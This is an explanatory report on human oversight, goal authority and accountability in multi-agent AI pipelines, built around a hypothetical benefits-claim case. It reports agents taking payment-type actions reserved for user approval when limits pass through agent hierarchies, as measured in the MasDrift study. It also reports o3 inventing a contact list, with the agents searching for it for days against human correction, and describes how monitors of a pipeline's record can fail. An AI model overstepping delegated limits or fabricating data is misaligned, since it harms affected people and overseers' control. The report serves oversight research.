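# Human validation and accountability in automated multi-agent systems

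## How agent pipelines work and where people stand in them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that pass work to one another. Someone gives an instruction, the agents plan and carry out the steps, and they produce a result such as a research summary, a piece of software, or a decision on a claim. People may see very little of the steps in between. Human validation means a person checks whether the work meets the goal set by someone with authority. Accountability means a person or body that can impose consequences requires someone to explain and justify what happened. The practical questions are which decisions people should keep for themselves, how well they check the rest, and who is accountable when a result harms someone.

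Large companies in particular are adopting agents quickly. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

### What an agent does

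A simple chatbot produces an answer and stops, whereas an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, and observes what happened. This lets the agent try a second approach when the first one fails.

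The central component is a large language model, software trained on a very large body of text to follow instructions and reply in text. The model cannot send a letter or open a database by itself. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it.

Definitions of an agent vary, and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features instead of giving a single definition. Its distinction between an agent's action-space and its autonomy is more useful for oversight. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach its goal, which depends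 on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An organisation can restrict either without changing the other. For example, an agent that can only read files but plans its own route through them has a small action-space and a good deal of autonomy, while one that can make payments but follows a fixed procedure has a large action-space and little autonomy.

### How agents divide a goal and pass work on

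Agents can work one after another, each taking the previous agent's output as input. They can work at the same time and hand work to each other when needed. Or a coordinating agent, the orchestrator, can split the goal into subtasks and assign them to specialist agents.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* describes in detail a working orchestrator built by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. When a user asks a research question, the lead agent plans a strategy, saves the plan to memory in case the conversation outgrows what the model can hold at once, and creates several subagents. Each subagent needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines them, decides whether to create more subagents, and then passes everything to another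 agent that matches claims to sources.

Much depends on those instructions. In early versions, the lead agent might tell its subagents little more than to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent then researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. When the division of labour works, it improves results. The multi-agent version beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Multi-agent systems also use about fifteen times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat.

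Agents hand instructions, results and permissions to one another, and each can go wrong in a different way. Reid and colleagues use an invented travel booking to show the problem with free text. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot sends a booking agent an accurate but incomplete sentence about the trip. The booking agent makes its usual assumption that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had sent a form with fields for departure airport and cabin class, the empty fields would have given the booking agent a reason to stop and ask.

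An agent that delegates work must also delegate some authority to do it, and Reid and colleagues recommend limiting that authority at every step to what the task needs. They also describe a weakness that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which an agent without permission to make a payment asks an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as already approved. Language models are prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

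It is less clear how many organisations run such systems. IMDA says agents commonly work together. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of industry representatives from Australia and elsewhere, and concluded that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026, outside coding tools and tightly limited services where one agent routes a query to another. The two accounts may differ mostly in what they count as coordination.

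*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) found that 68% of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), summarising the same survey of 306 practitioners, reports that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Agents have improved quickly since then, so they may now take more steps before a person has to intervene.

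### A housing-benefit claim

A hypothetical public agency uses five agents to handle housing benefit claims. An orchestrator receives each claim and assigns the work. An evidence agent gathers payslips, bank records and the tenancy agreement, and extracts the facts. An assessment agent applies the benefit rules and proposes an award or a refusal. An ethics agent examines the proposal for unfair treatment and can object. An action agent sends the letters and the payments. A caseworker supervises the whole process.

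One month a claimant's employer pays her usual wage of €1,400 plus €1,200 in back pay from the year before. Under the rules, back pay does not count as regular income, but the evidence agent adds the two sums and records a monthly income of €2,600. The limit for her household is €2,000, so the assessment agent applies the rule correctly to the wrong figure and proposes a refusal. The ethics agent raises no objection because it finds that the rule is the same for everyone, the reasons match the file and the letter mentions the right to appeal. The orchestrator marks every subtask complete, and the action agent sends the refusal and stops her payment, which leaves her in arrears when her rent is next due.

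Only the evidence agent misread anything. The others worked from its record and never went back to the payslip.

Several parties had a hand in this refusal, or have to live with it:

| Party | In the example | What that party can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that supplied the language model | The model's general behaviour, in every system that uses it |
| Pipeline developer | The company that built and connected the five agents | How the work is split, what crosses each handoff, where a person can step in |
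| Operator | The agency | Whether to use the system, for which claims, and with how many staff |
| Supervisor | The caseworker | Individual cases, so far as the design and the workload allow |
| Principal | The agency's leadership, within benefits law | The goal itself, and any change to it |
| Affected person | The claimant | Very little, apart from supplying evidence and appealing |

This report uses "principal" as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does, to mean the person or institution with authority to establish or revise the system's goal. The paper distinguishes the principal from the beneficiaries, the people whose interests the system should serve. The claimant is a beneficiary. Her landlord, who goes unpaid, is also affected, but the system was not designed to serve landlords.

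One person can hold several of these roles. Somebody who uses a coding agent at home sets the goal, approves the actions and lives with the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that asking users for approval during a run blurs the line between user and overseer, so that one person must pursue a task and oversee it at the same time. The benefits agency has the opposite problem, because the work is spread over three organisations. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable, secure and trustworthy.

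### Which parts of the work to automate

"Automating benefit claims" could mean several quite different things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages:

1. acquiring information;
2. analysing it;
3. deciding what to do;
4. carrying out the action.

Designers can choose separately how much to automate each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. The benefits agency could let software collect every document and send every letter while a caseworker decides all refusals.

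The stages do not correspond one-to-one with the five agents. The evidence agent acquires information and also analyses it when it adds up the payslip. The assessment agent does more analysis and then proposes a decision. The ethics agent examines another agent's decision, and the orchestrator makes decisions about the work, not the claim. The back-pay mistake is an error of analysis, so if the agency involves its caseworker only at the decision stage, she sees a household over the limit and a correctly applied rule.

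Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge automation first by its effect on human performance, and only then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. They reasoned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The caseworker who used to read payslips now reads summaries of them, which is a different job in which she can make different mistakes.

### In the loop and on the loop

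A system with a human in the loop cannot proceed until a person acts, so the refusal letter waits until the caseworker approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The letter goes out without the caseworker's approval, but she can stop or reverse it if she notices something wrong on her screen. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but approving every action in advance is only one way to provide it.

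People use "human in the loop" to mean different things. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises the consequential act. In machine learning, people supply feedback that developers use to train the model. Two officials can therefore agree that a system needs a human in the loop but want that person to do different things.

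IMDA sets out four degrees of human involvement. In the first, the agent proposes and a person approves every action. In the second, the agent and the person work together, and the person approves significant steps such as writing to a database. In the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or when something fails. In the fourth, it needs no approval, and a person observes the work or audits it afterwards. Observing and auditing are not equivalent, because someone who audits the work afterwards is too late to stop it. For example, a caseworker who first reads the log a week after the payment stopped is not on the loop in any useful sense.

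### Four meanings of responsibility

When the claimant asks who is responsible for the refusal, she could be asking who or what caused it, who is to blame, who should explain it or who should pay. The academic literature does not clearly separate these meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of accountability.

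An agent or person is causally responsible for an outcome if their conduct helped bring it about. The evidence agent's sum and the employer's decision to pay everything in one month both caused this outcome, but nobody would blame the employer. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example that shows how little follows from causation. Someone who leaves a bus seat empty may be causally responsible for the marriage of the two people who met across it.

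Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise, and it depends on what a person knew, intended and was able to do. The caseworker's share looks very different depending on whether she had ten minutes and the payslip or ten seconds and a summary.

Accountability is a relationship between someone who must give an account and someone entitled to demand it. Cranefield and Oren divide it into three phases. The first party reports what it did, the two parties debate it, and the second party passes judgement, possibly with a sanction or an order to put things right. Ancient Athens made its elected officials give such an account before a public assembly ten times a year. The head of the benefits agency might give one before an ombudsman.

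Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. The law sometimes imposes it on a party that did nothing blameworthy.

All four meanings concern a harm that has already happened. Responsibility can also mean a task that someone has taken on, and in that sense the caseworker was responsible for supervising the claim before anything went wrong. These kinds of responsibility can fall on different parties. An agent may have caused the refusal, the agency may have to explain it and one of the suppliers may have to pay, while no individual seems to deserve the blame. Philosophers call this situation a responsibility gap.

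### Why more agents are harder to oversee

The most obvious difficulty is that agents act faster than people can review their actions, and each added agent creates more to review. Suppose each of the agency's five agents takes ten steps on a claim and the agency handles 200 claims a day, for a total of 10,000 steps. A caseworker with a seven-and-a-half-hour day would have less than three seconds to review each step, so she will look at only a few of them or at a summary.

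The intermediate work is also hard to read. Mitchell and colleagues describe a dense, quickly produced stream of plans, tool calls and messages between components, some of it in places that change or disappear. When separate agents plan, execute and evaluate, their exchanges can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. A full log does not entirely solve this, because the reasons for a decision are scattered across several agents' records, and an agent's written reasoning does not always match what drove its action. In the housing case, the caseworker reads "income above limit", but the addition error is further back, in the evidence agent's working.

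Some failures appear only when agents interact. Anthropic found that small changes to its lead agent could unpredictably alter how the subagents behaved. Another case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues report that four agents were organising an event there in mid-2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look the list up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

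The invented list was an ordinary error by one agent, and a test of o3 alone might have revealed a similar one. But the four-day search could not have happened without the shared file and the other agents. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing all the agents together in a controlled environment, where they interact over many rounds, although this is harder than testing each agent separately.

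## Who sets and revises the goal

Testing all the agents together can show whether a pipeline does what its principal wants, but only if the principal has made clear what that is. Suppose the leadership of the housing-benefit agency tells its pipeline to clear the backlog by the end of March and to refuse nobody who is entitled. Both instructions are reasonable, and on most claims they do not conflict. When they do, a person or an agent has to choose between them.

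### Clarifying a goal and changing it

Li and colleagues distinguish clarifying a goal, which takes information, from setting or revising one, which takes authority. They use "authority" to mean a standing that someone holds under an institution's rules. If the evidence agent asks whether back pay counts as regular income, anyone who knows the benefit rules can answer, including another agent. If the orchestrator asks whether it may refuse claims with missing documents to meet the deadline, the agency's leadership has to decide, within the limits of benefits law, because the answer can't be looked up.

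Some questions are harder to classify, such as whether a claim leaves the backlog once the agency has written to ask for a missing payslip. This is a request for a definition if the leadership has already decided the point. But if nobody has thought about it, whoever answers is making policy, whether that is a director, a caseworker or a language model.

Suppose an agency has 30 working days to decide a backlog of 6,000 claims, or 200 a day. Each day, 20 claims come with a payslip that the evidence agent cannot read with confidence. The pipeline could write to those claimants and wait, but if replies take two weeks, about 200 claims will still be open at the deadline. It could refuse all the unclear claims and let people appeal, which meets the deadline but turns away some who are entitled. Or it could pay them provisionally and recover any overpayments later, which satisfies both instructions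 but spends public money in a way the leadership may not have meant to allow.

The orchestrator can make this choice without anyone noticing, through how it divides the work. If it tells the assessment agent to award or refuse every claim on the day it arrives, the agent can no longer wait. The subtasks include the deadline but omit the protection for entitled claimants, so the assessment agent may carry out its own subtask perfectly without protecting them.

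In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often limits get lost in this way. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks, each combining work the user wanted with actions the user had reserved for explicit approval. In one, the agents had to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user agreed. The payment tool was available throughout. The tasks involved no attacker or malicious instructions.

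A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% when one supervising agent divided the work among others, and 19.8% with three levels of supervising agents. Networks of agents with no overall supervisor had a rate of about 0.7%, but they completed only 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% for the supervised hierarchies. The taller hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth. It does show that models often breach a limit passed on by other agents, even if they respect it when the user gives it to them directly.

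Principals also want agents to adapt, so not every departure from the original plan is a fault. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says an agent may change priorities when new intelligence arrives but should not pursue a misreading of what was intended. It finds several proposed measures of goal drift but no standard test yet that separates the two cases. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recommends measuring losses against the principal's mandate as well as against task success. The agency would then count entitled people refused as well as claims closed, because the orchestrator's same-day rule would look like a success if only closed claims were counted.

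### Setting the conditions before the run

Requiring a person to approve every step keeps authority with the principal but removes most of the reason for using agents. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the principal should do much of the oversight before the agent starts and after it finishes.

In one example, an agent handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. It declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to mentoring and would object to this pattern, but she could not have seen it in any single refusal. Reviewing totals afterwards would reveal it only if she had already decided what to compare them with.

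The argument builds on Thomas Sheridan's work on supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's job into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. People find monitoring the hardest of these to keep up, because attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. Managers who delegate to employees also concentrate on giving instructions beforehand and assessing the work afterwards. But an employee has learned the expectations of a profession, and a manager can check the employee's understanding in conversation. Baum and colleagues think neither is reliably true of an AI agent, so the principal has to write more down.

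What the principal writes is a "normative agenda", a documented and revisable statement of the conditions under which the agent works. It has four kinds of content, shown here with entries the benefits agency might choose:

| Content | What it covers | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Clear the backlog by the end of March, but let a claim run late if the alternative is refusing someone who may be entitled |
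| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools and data are allowed | The pipeline may award and pay, but may not refuse a claim because a document is missing |
| Considerations | Values and norms for cases the rules do not decide | A wrong refusal can cost a household its home, so it is worse than a delay |
| Escalation triggers | When to hand the case to a person | Recorded income is more than 25% above the previous month's |

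The last entry would have sent the back-pay claim to the caseworker, since the back pay nearly doubled the recorded income.

The principal does not have to foresee everything, because much of an agenda comes from the roles she already holds. The research leader, for instance, is bound by her institution's confidentiality rules before she writes her agenda. The agenda should not be a closed list of rules, because good reasons have exceptions. The leader's agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not when the person asking is a long-standing collaborator who also writes as a journalist. If the agenda includes the reason for a rule, the agent has some basis for recognising such a case.

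The agent then plans and acts within the agenda, but the agenda constrains it only if there are working mechanisms to keep it there. These mechanisms are of three kinds. Training can make the model responsive to the reasons in the agenda, limits inside the system can block particular tools, and outside safeguards such as monitors can stop the run or call a person.

Afterwards the principal inspects whole sequences of actions and revises the agenda. Inspection can reveal a commitment she held but never wrote down, as with the students, or show where the agent had to choose because the agenda gave no ranking. It also gives affected people a chance to object. Baum and colleagues call the cycle a spiral because each round should leave the agenda more complete. The cycle can run at several speeds, so a caseworker might read a sample of refusals every day while the agency's leadership reviews the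 pattern every month. The caseworker may be the first to see that the deadline is hurting people, but she cannot move it unless the leadership has given her that power.

The records must also be usable by people, so justifications that only machines can read would not count as inspectable, however many there are. Revisions must take effect quickly enough that the next inspection covers work done under the new agenda.

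### Tracking and tracing

Baum and colleagues connect this procedure to the idea of meaningful human control, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. Meaningful human control has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

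A system can track proximal reasons and miss distal ones. Proximal reasons are immediate and narrow, such as the reason to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and more remote from any single action, such as a driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car could respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction and still fail to follow that plan. Similarly, the correspondence agent handles each diary clash well but misses the commitment to mentoring. A normative agenda puts distal reasons into a form the agent can respond to.

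Based on the definition of tracking, the benefits agency could test the pipeline by removing "refuse nobody who is entitled" from the agenda and rerunning a set of doubtful claims. If the pipeline made the same decisions, that would be good evidence that it had not been tracking the goal.

Tracing could fail even if the pipeline passed. The leadership may understand the law and the deadline but not know how the orchestrator splits a claim. The company that built the pipeline may know how it splits a claim but not understand the law or the deadline. The caseworker may see only summaries.

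### Four ways the arrangement can fail

A specification failure occurs when the principal writes an incomplete or unsuitable agenda. Here, the leadership would have caused one if it had issued both instructions without saying which comes first.

In a translation failure, the agenda is adequate but the system does not put it in a form the agent can use. For example, the leadership might rank the two goals correctly, but the software reduces them to a target for claims closed per day. A compliance failure happens later, when the assessment agent receives the ranking in usable form but refuses the doubtful claims anyway.

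An inspection failure occurs when nobody checks the agent's conduct against the agenda. Reviewers may have skipped the check, or the logs may have been inadequate for it.

All four failures could produce the same refusal letter, but they need different remedies. A specification failure requires the agency to rewrite its agenda, while a translation failure requires changes to the software between the agenda and the agents. To tell the failures apart, an investigator needs the agenda as written, the instructions each agent received and a record of what each agent did. Baum and colleagues attribute specification failures and careless inspection to the principal, and most of the rest to the system's provider. They also hold that a principal can owe an explanation for harm without being at fault, a doctrine called strict moral answerability.

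This is a philosophical proposal, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. It covers only a single principal and excludes systems whose agents negotiate jointly, cases where several people share oversight, and principals that are institutions. The benefits agency is an institution, so applying the proposal there goes beyond its scope. According to the proposal, current agent systems probably do not meet its conditions, and if so, organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do.

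Xu and colleagues tested two ways of preserving the user's limits across several agents. The first compared every pending action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models tested and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed a set of permissions from agent to agent, and each agent could narrow the permissions but not widen them. This blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the task required and lowered completion by up to 36.3 percentage points.

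The result supports checking each agent's actions against one authoritative agenda rather than having each agent pass its own version to the next. But the benchmark scored compliance with explicit prohibitions, such as issuing no payment before approval. Checking a refusal against "refuse nobody who is entitled" is much harder, because the checker would have to know who is entitled.

### What scientists keep for themselves

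Scientific research offers some of the most detailed designs for dividing authority between people and agents. In their survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) expect scientists to spend less time deciding how to do the work and more deciding what to pursue and why. In their account, people set the goals and agents pursue subgoals. However, the *MasDrift* results show that a subtask does not always stay within the goal it came from.

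Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, built and tested Brain Researcher, a system for analysing brain scans. For analyses planned in advance, the researcher sets the question, the acceptable analyses, the required checks and the limits on any resulting claim. The system can record these decisions on a "commitment card" before the analysis runs, sealed so that later changes are detectable. It then runs the analysis and gives each claim a status, such as accepted, qualified or blocked. The researcher interprets the results and writes them up.

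In a benchmark of 60 tasks across seven models, Brain Researcher raised the share of correct first choices of tool from 23.3% to 93.6%. This large gain reflects the combined effect of tools, stored knowledge and constraints, so it is weak evidence about the division of authority. A mistake in one of the case studies is more informative. Because of a technical fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over the work and counted any statistically significant result as support for a hypothesis, even when the result pointed the wrong way. The hypothesis then appeared to hold under nearly every method of analysis. The automated review missed the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code and the outputs. After correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. The team then added an automatic check for the direction of results, so a person may no longer be needed to catch this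 mistake.

BLAZE, which Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, describe, spreads human decisions across a whole research project. It has five checkpoints:

1. topic selection, where people judge relevance, feasibility and scope;
2. idea formation, where they judge novelty, evidence and expected contribution;
3. experimentation, where they consider cost, sensitive data and use of resources;
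4. submission, where they assess the claims and the evidence for them;
5. ethics and authorship, where they consider attribution and responsible disclosure.

BLAZE records who made each decision, when and why, and which version of the work they approved. A "PI agent", named after the principal investigator who leads a research project, maintains the research direction. When agents disagree, "the PI or human controller adjudicates", so it is unclear whether a person settles every dispute.

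Yao and colleagues report three completed analyses, which they say do not establish general gains in reliability, efficiency or quality. They have also preregistered a randomised study with 50 students to examine whether AI feedback helps people detect major problems in research. This study will not directly test the five checkpoints.

Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, propose a rule that would apply even if AI did all of the execution. For a claim *g*, they write:

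P(g) = 1 ⇒ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

Researchers may present a claim as scientifically warranted, P(g) = 1, only if they have completed the required human-controlled verification, V(g) = 1, and at least one identifiable person takes responsibility, so that R(g), the set of responsible people, is not empty. The rule is the same however much of the work AI did. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a verified claim can still be false or not worth publishing.

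| Design | What people keep | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Brain Researcher (Chen and colleagues) | The question, the acceptable analyses, the checks, the scope of claims and interpretation | Benchmarks and case studies |
| BLAZE (Yao and colleagues) | Decisions at five checkpoints, including submission | Three limited analyses; a controlled study is planned |
| Stoyanov and Ilieva's framework | The problem, the criteria for verification and the decision to publish | Proposed only |

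None of this work compares the same pipeline with and without the powers reserved for people. The designs show that this division of powers can work, at least in Brain Researcher's case, but not how much it improves the science.

### When the developer sets the order of priority

The agency writes its own agenda, but the company that supplies its language model also builds priorities into the model. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a draft set of such priorities for Microsoft's own models. Microsoft released the 37-page document in September 2026 to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

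Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail a task if they could complete it only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it describes only intended behaviour.

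In the benefits pipeline, a model that followed this ranking would leave a claim undecided rather than break a rule against refusing claims with missing documents. But the model would have to know about the rule, which the orchestrator might have left out of the subtask. The ranking also covers only conflicts between people's control and the model's pursuit of a task, so the agency still has to decide whether its deadline matters more than the risk of a wrong refusal.

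### Whether advance rules give only an illusion of control

Baum and colleagues take seriously the objection that an agency could write an impressive agenda, hold regular inspections and keep every log, yet have little influence over what its agents do. The documents could satisfy a regulator and reassure the public without changing how the pipeline runs.

They reply that an agenda that gives reasons differs from a compliance checklist, that reading whole sequences of actions differs from merely storing records of them, and that the principal remains answerable whether or not she went through the formal procedure. They concede that none of this prevents an illusion of control, and claim only that it makes one easier to identify.

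The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because someone still has to check. The agency could change an instruction and see whether decisions change, as in the tracking test, or insert invented claims with known answers and see whether inspectors notice the wrong refusals. It would also have to give inspectors enough time. Baum and colleagues accept that a sound design will fail if it asks too much of an unsupported person.

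### Whether AI might propose better goals

The other objection is that people may not be the best source of goals. In one case, Chen and colleagues used Brain Researcher to study how an AI model that predicts brain activity represents different kinds of sound. The largest change between the model's early and late layers was in how it separated tools from voices, but this varied between collections of recordings. Brain Researcher proposed comparing speech with tools instead, because that pattern was more coherent and the team could test it on new recordings. The researcher approved the question and fixed the analysis before seeing the new results. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the separation between speech and tools became smaller in the later layers, as expected. The same pattern appeared in three of four unused collections in a further test, but the result was statistically inconclusive.

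Similarly, after reading thousands of files, an agent in the benefits pipeline might notice that the March deadline is causing wrong refusals and suggest prioritizing claims from people close to eviction. That might well be a better goal than the one the leadership chose.

Li and colleagues would let AI analyse the options and advise, but leave the decision to the principal. Making a good proposal does not confer the right to adopt it, just as a consultant who is right about housing policy may not change the benefit rules. People who keep the decision can still accept a better idea from the system, as the researcher in the brain study did by accepting its question.

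This reply works best when the principal can judge the proposal independently. The researcher could test the new question on fresh recordings. The agency could test whether putting eviction cases first reduces evictions, but it can't determine by experiment how many delayed claims one avoided eviction is worth. If the leadership approves whatever the agent recommends, its authority is only formal.

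Human authority over a goal does not make the goal good. If the benefits agency's leaders wanted to save money by wrongly refusing claims, they could write a clear agenda, inspect it diligently and get exactly what they asked for. Li and colleagues leave the legitimacy of the principal's standard outside their framework, for society to judge. In the agency's case, courts, legislators and voters would judge it.

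## Checking work as it passes between agents

Once the principal has set a goal, someone or something has to check that the agents' work still serves it. In the housing-benefit claim, no later agent compared the recorded income with the payslip. Li and colleagues first consider what information a check needs, then who should carry it out and how often.

### What a record cannot settle

A pipeline's record is everything the system can read, including its inputs, intermediate states, outputs and logs. Li and colleagues prove that sometimes no monitor, however good, can tell from the record alone whether a run has departed from its goal. Suppose two runs leave the same record, but only one of them served the goal. A monitor that reads only the record gives both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.

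If two runs leave the same record, adding more monitors of that record does not help tell the runs apart. Each monitor gives the same verdict on both, so a majority vote, or any other way of combining the verdicts, also gives the same result. A monitor that guesses at random is equally likely to raise an alarm on either run. The proof assumes nothing about how the monitor works, so the limit also applies to more capable models.

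The result applies only where two such runs can occur, which designers have to establish for each deployment. In the back-pay error, it applied to the assessment agent but not to the pipeline as a whole, because the payslip was in the file. The agent worked only from the recorded total, so it could not distinguish a claimant who earns €2,600 every month from one who earned €1,400 and received €1,200 in back pay. Passing on the payslip along with the total would let it tell them apart. A well-forged payslip is harder to detect because the whole file would look the same as an honest one, so the agency would have to ask the employer or the tax office.

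Li and colleagues give the example of an invented citation. A bibliography entry can list an author, title, journal and year whether or not the work exists, so a reader of the citing paper has to search the literature to tell a real entry from an invented one.

### The Deloitte report

According to Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025), the Australian government paid Deloitte Australia AU$440,000 for a report that cited nonexistent academic works and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte had reviewed the IT system behind Australia's welfare compliance rules, and the government published the report in July 2025.

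Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance later released. Near the end of the project, staff used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the software the full source list and the draft citations. They then reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others.

A journalist's enquiry about a Deloitte report, in correspondence released by the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, shows that some errors take more checking to find than others. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. A catalogue search would have revealed this. Another entry gave the right author, journal and volume for an article by Terry Carney but the wrong title, so a checker would have had to look up the article. The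 journalist also objected that Deloitte had used the article to justify a design principle when Carney had argued against excessive conditions on welfare, a problem a checker could find only by reading the article.

The errors became public after Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media. Deloitte corrected the report, maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, and agreed to a partial refund. Fortune (2025) later reported fabricated research in another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada. The Australian case involved people using AI tools rather than a pipeline of agents, but the weak point was a handoff, where the reviewers apparently had the source list but did not check every finished citation against it.

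### How far apart checkpoints can be

Li and colleagues also prove that no general test can establish in advance whether a system will keep its goal forever. A system could, for example, run another program in the background and change its goal if that program ever finishes. A test that always predicted whether such systems keep their goals would also predict whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that. The proof rules out only a test that works for every possible system over an unlimited future, so engineers can still verify particular systems or a fixed number of steps. For the benefits agency, a better reason to check during runs is that its agents make mistakes.

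The spacing of those checks depends on how often the mistakes occur. Li and colleagues divide a run into decision units, each of which includes any checking and correcting the agent does before it finishes that piece of work. For a coding agent, one unit might be a cycle of editing, testing and retrying. The calculation uses three quantities:

- *p* is the minimum probability that a unit is correct, given that the units before it were correct;
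- *L* is the number of units between two checkpoints;
- τ (tau) is the required probability that all the units in that stretch are correct before the checkpoint corrects anything.

If the stretch starts from a correct state, the first unit is correct with probability at least *p*, the first two with probability at least *p* × *p*, and all *L* units with probability at least *p*^*L*. The units need not be independent, because *p* already takes the earlier ones into account. The requirement is therefore

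*p*^*L* ≥ τ.

Taking logarithms gives *L* ln *p* ≥ ln τ. Since *p* is below 1, ln *p* is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality, so *L* ≤ ln τ / ln *p*. The longest stretch that meets the requirement is this value rounded down to a whole number:

*L*\* = ⌊ln τ / ln *p*⌋.

With *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the division gives 13.5, so the checkpoints can be 13 units apart. With *p* = 0.99 and τ = 0.9, it gives 10.5, so they can be 10 apart.

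| | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.95 | 13 units | 2 units |
| *p* = 0.99 | 68 units | 10 units |

Raising an agent's reliability from 95% to 99% cuts its error rate to a fifth, so checkpoints can be about five times as far apart. Li and colleagues also want a check before any serious irreversible action, wherever the action falls in the sequence.

### The risk over a whole run

A target of τ = 0.5 sounds low, but the checkpoint is there to correct what went wrong. Let *q* be the minimum probability that a checkpoint finds and corrects an error when there is one, and assume it leaves correct work alone. A stretch then ends in a correct state with probability at least *p*^*L* + (1 − *p*^*L*)*q*. For a run with *k* checkpoints, the probability that at least one of them leaves an error in place is at most

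1 − [*p*^*L* + (1 − *p*^*L*)*q*]^*k*.

Li and colleagues consider a task of 100 units, in which each unit is correct with probability *p* = 0.95 and each checkpoint fixes an incorrect stretch with probability *q* = 0.99. There is a checkpoint every 13 units and one at the end, eight in total. Each stretch is correct with probability at least 0.513 before its check and at least 0.9951 after it. The risk that an error remains after all eight checkpoints is at most 3.83%.

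For a single check at the end of the same task, the corresponding limit is lower, at 0.99%, but this does not make one late check the better choice. The two limits describe different events, because the 3.83% counts every failed checkpoint, even if a later one repairs the damage. The 0.99% also holds only if the final check can still correct 99% of faulty runs after 100 units of work.

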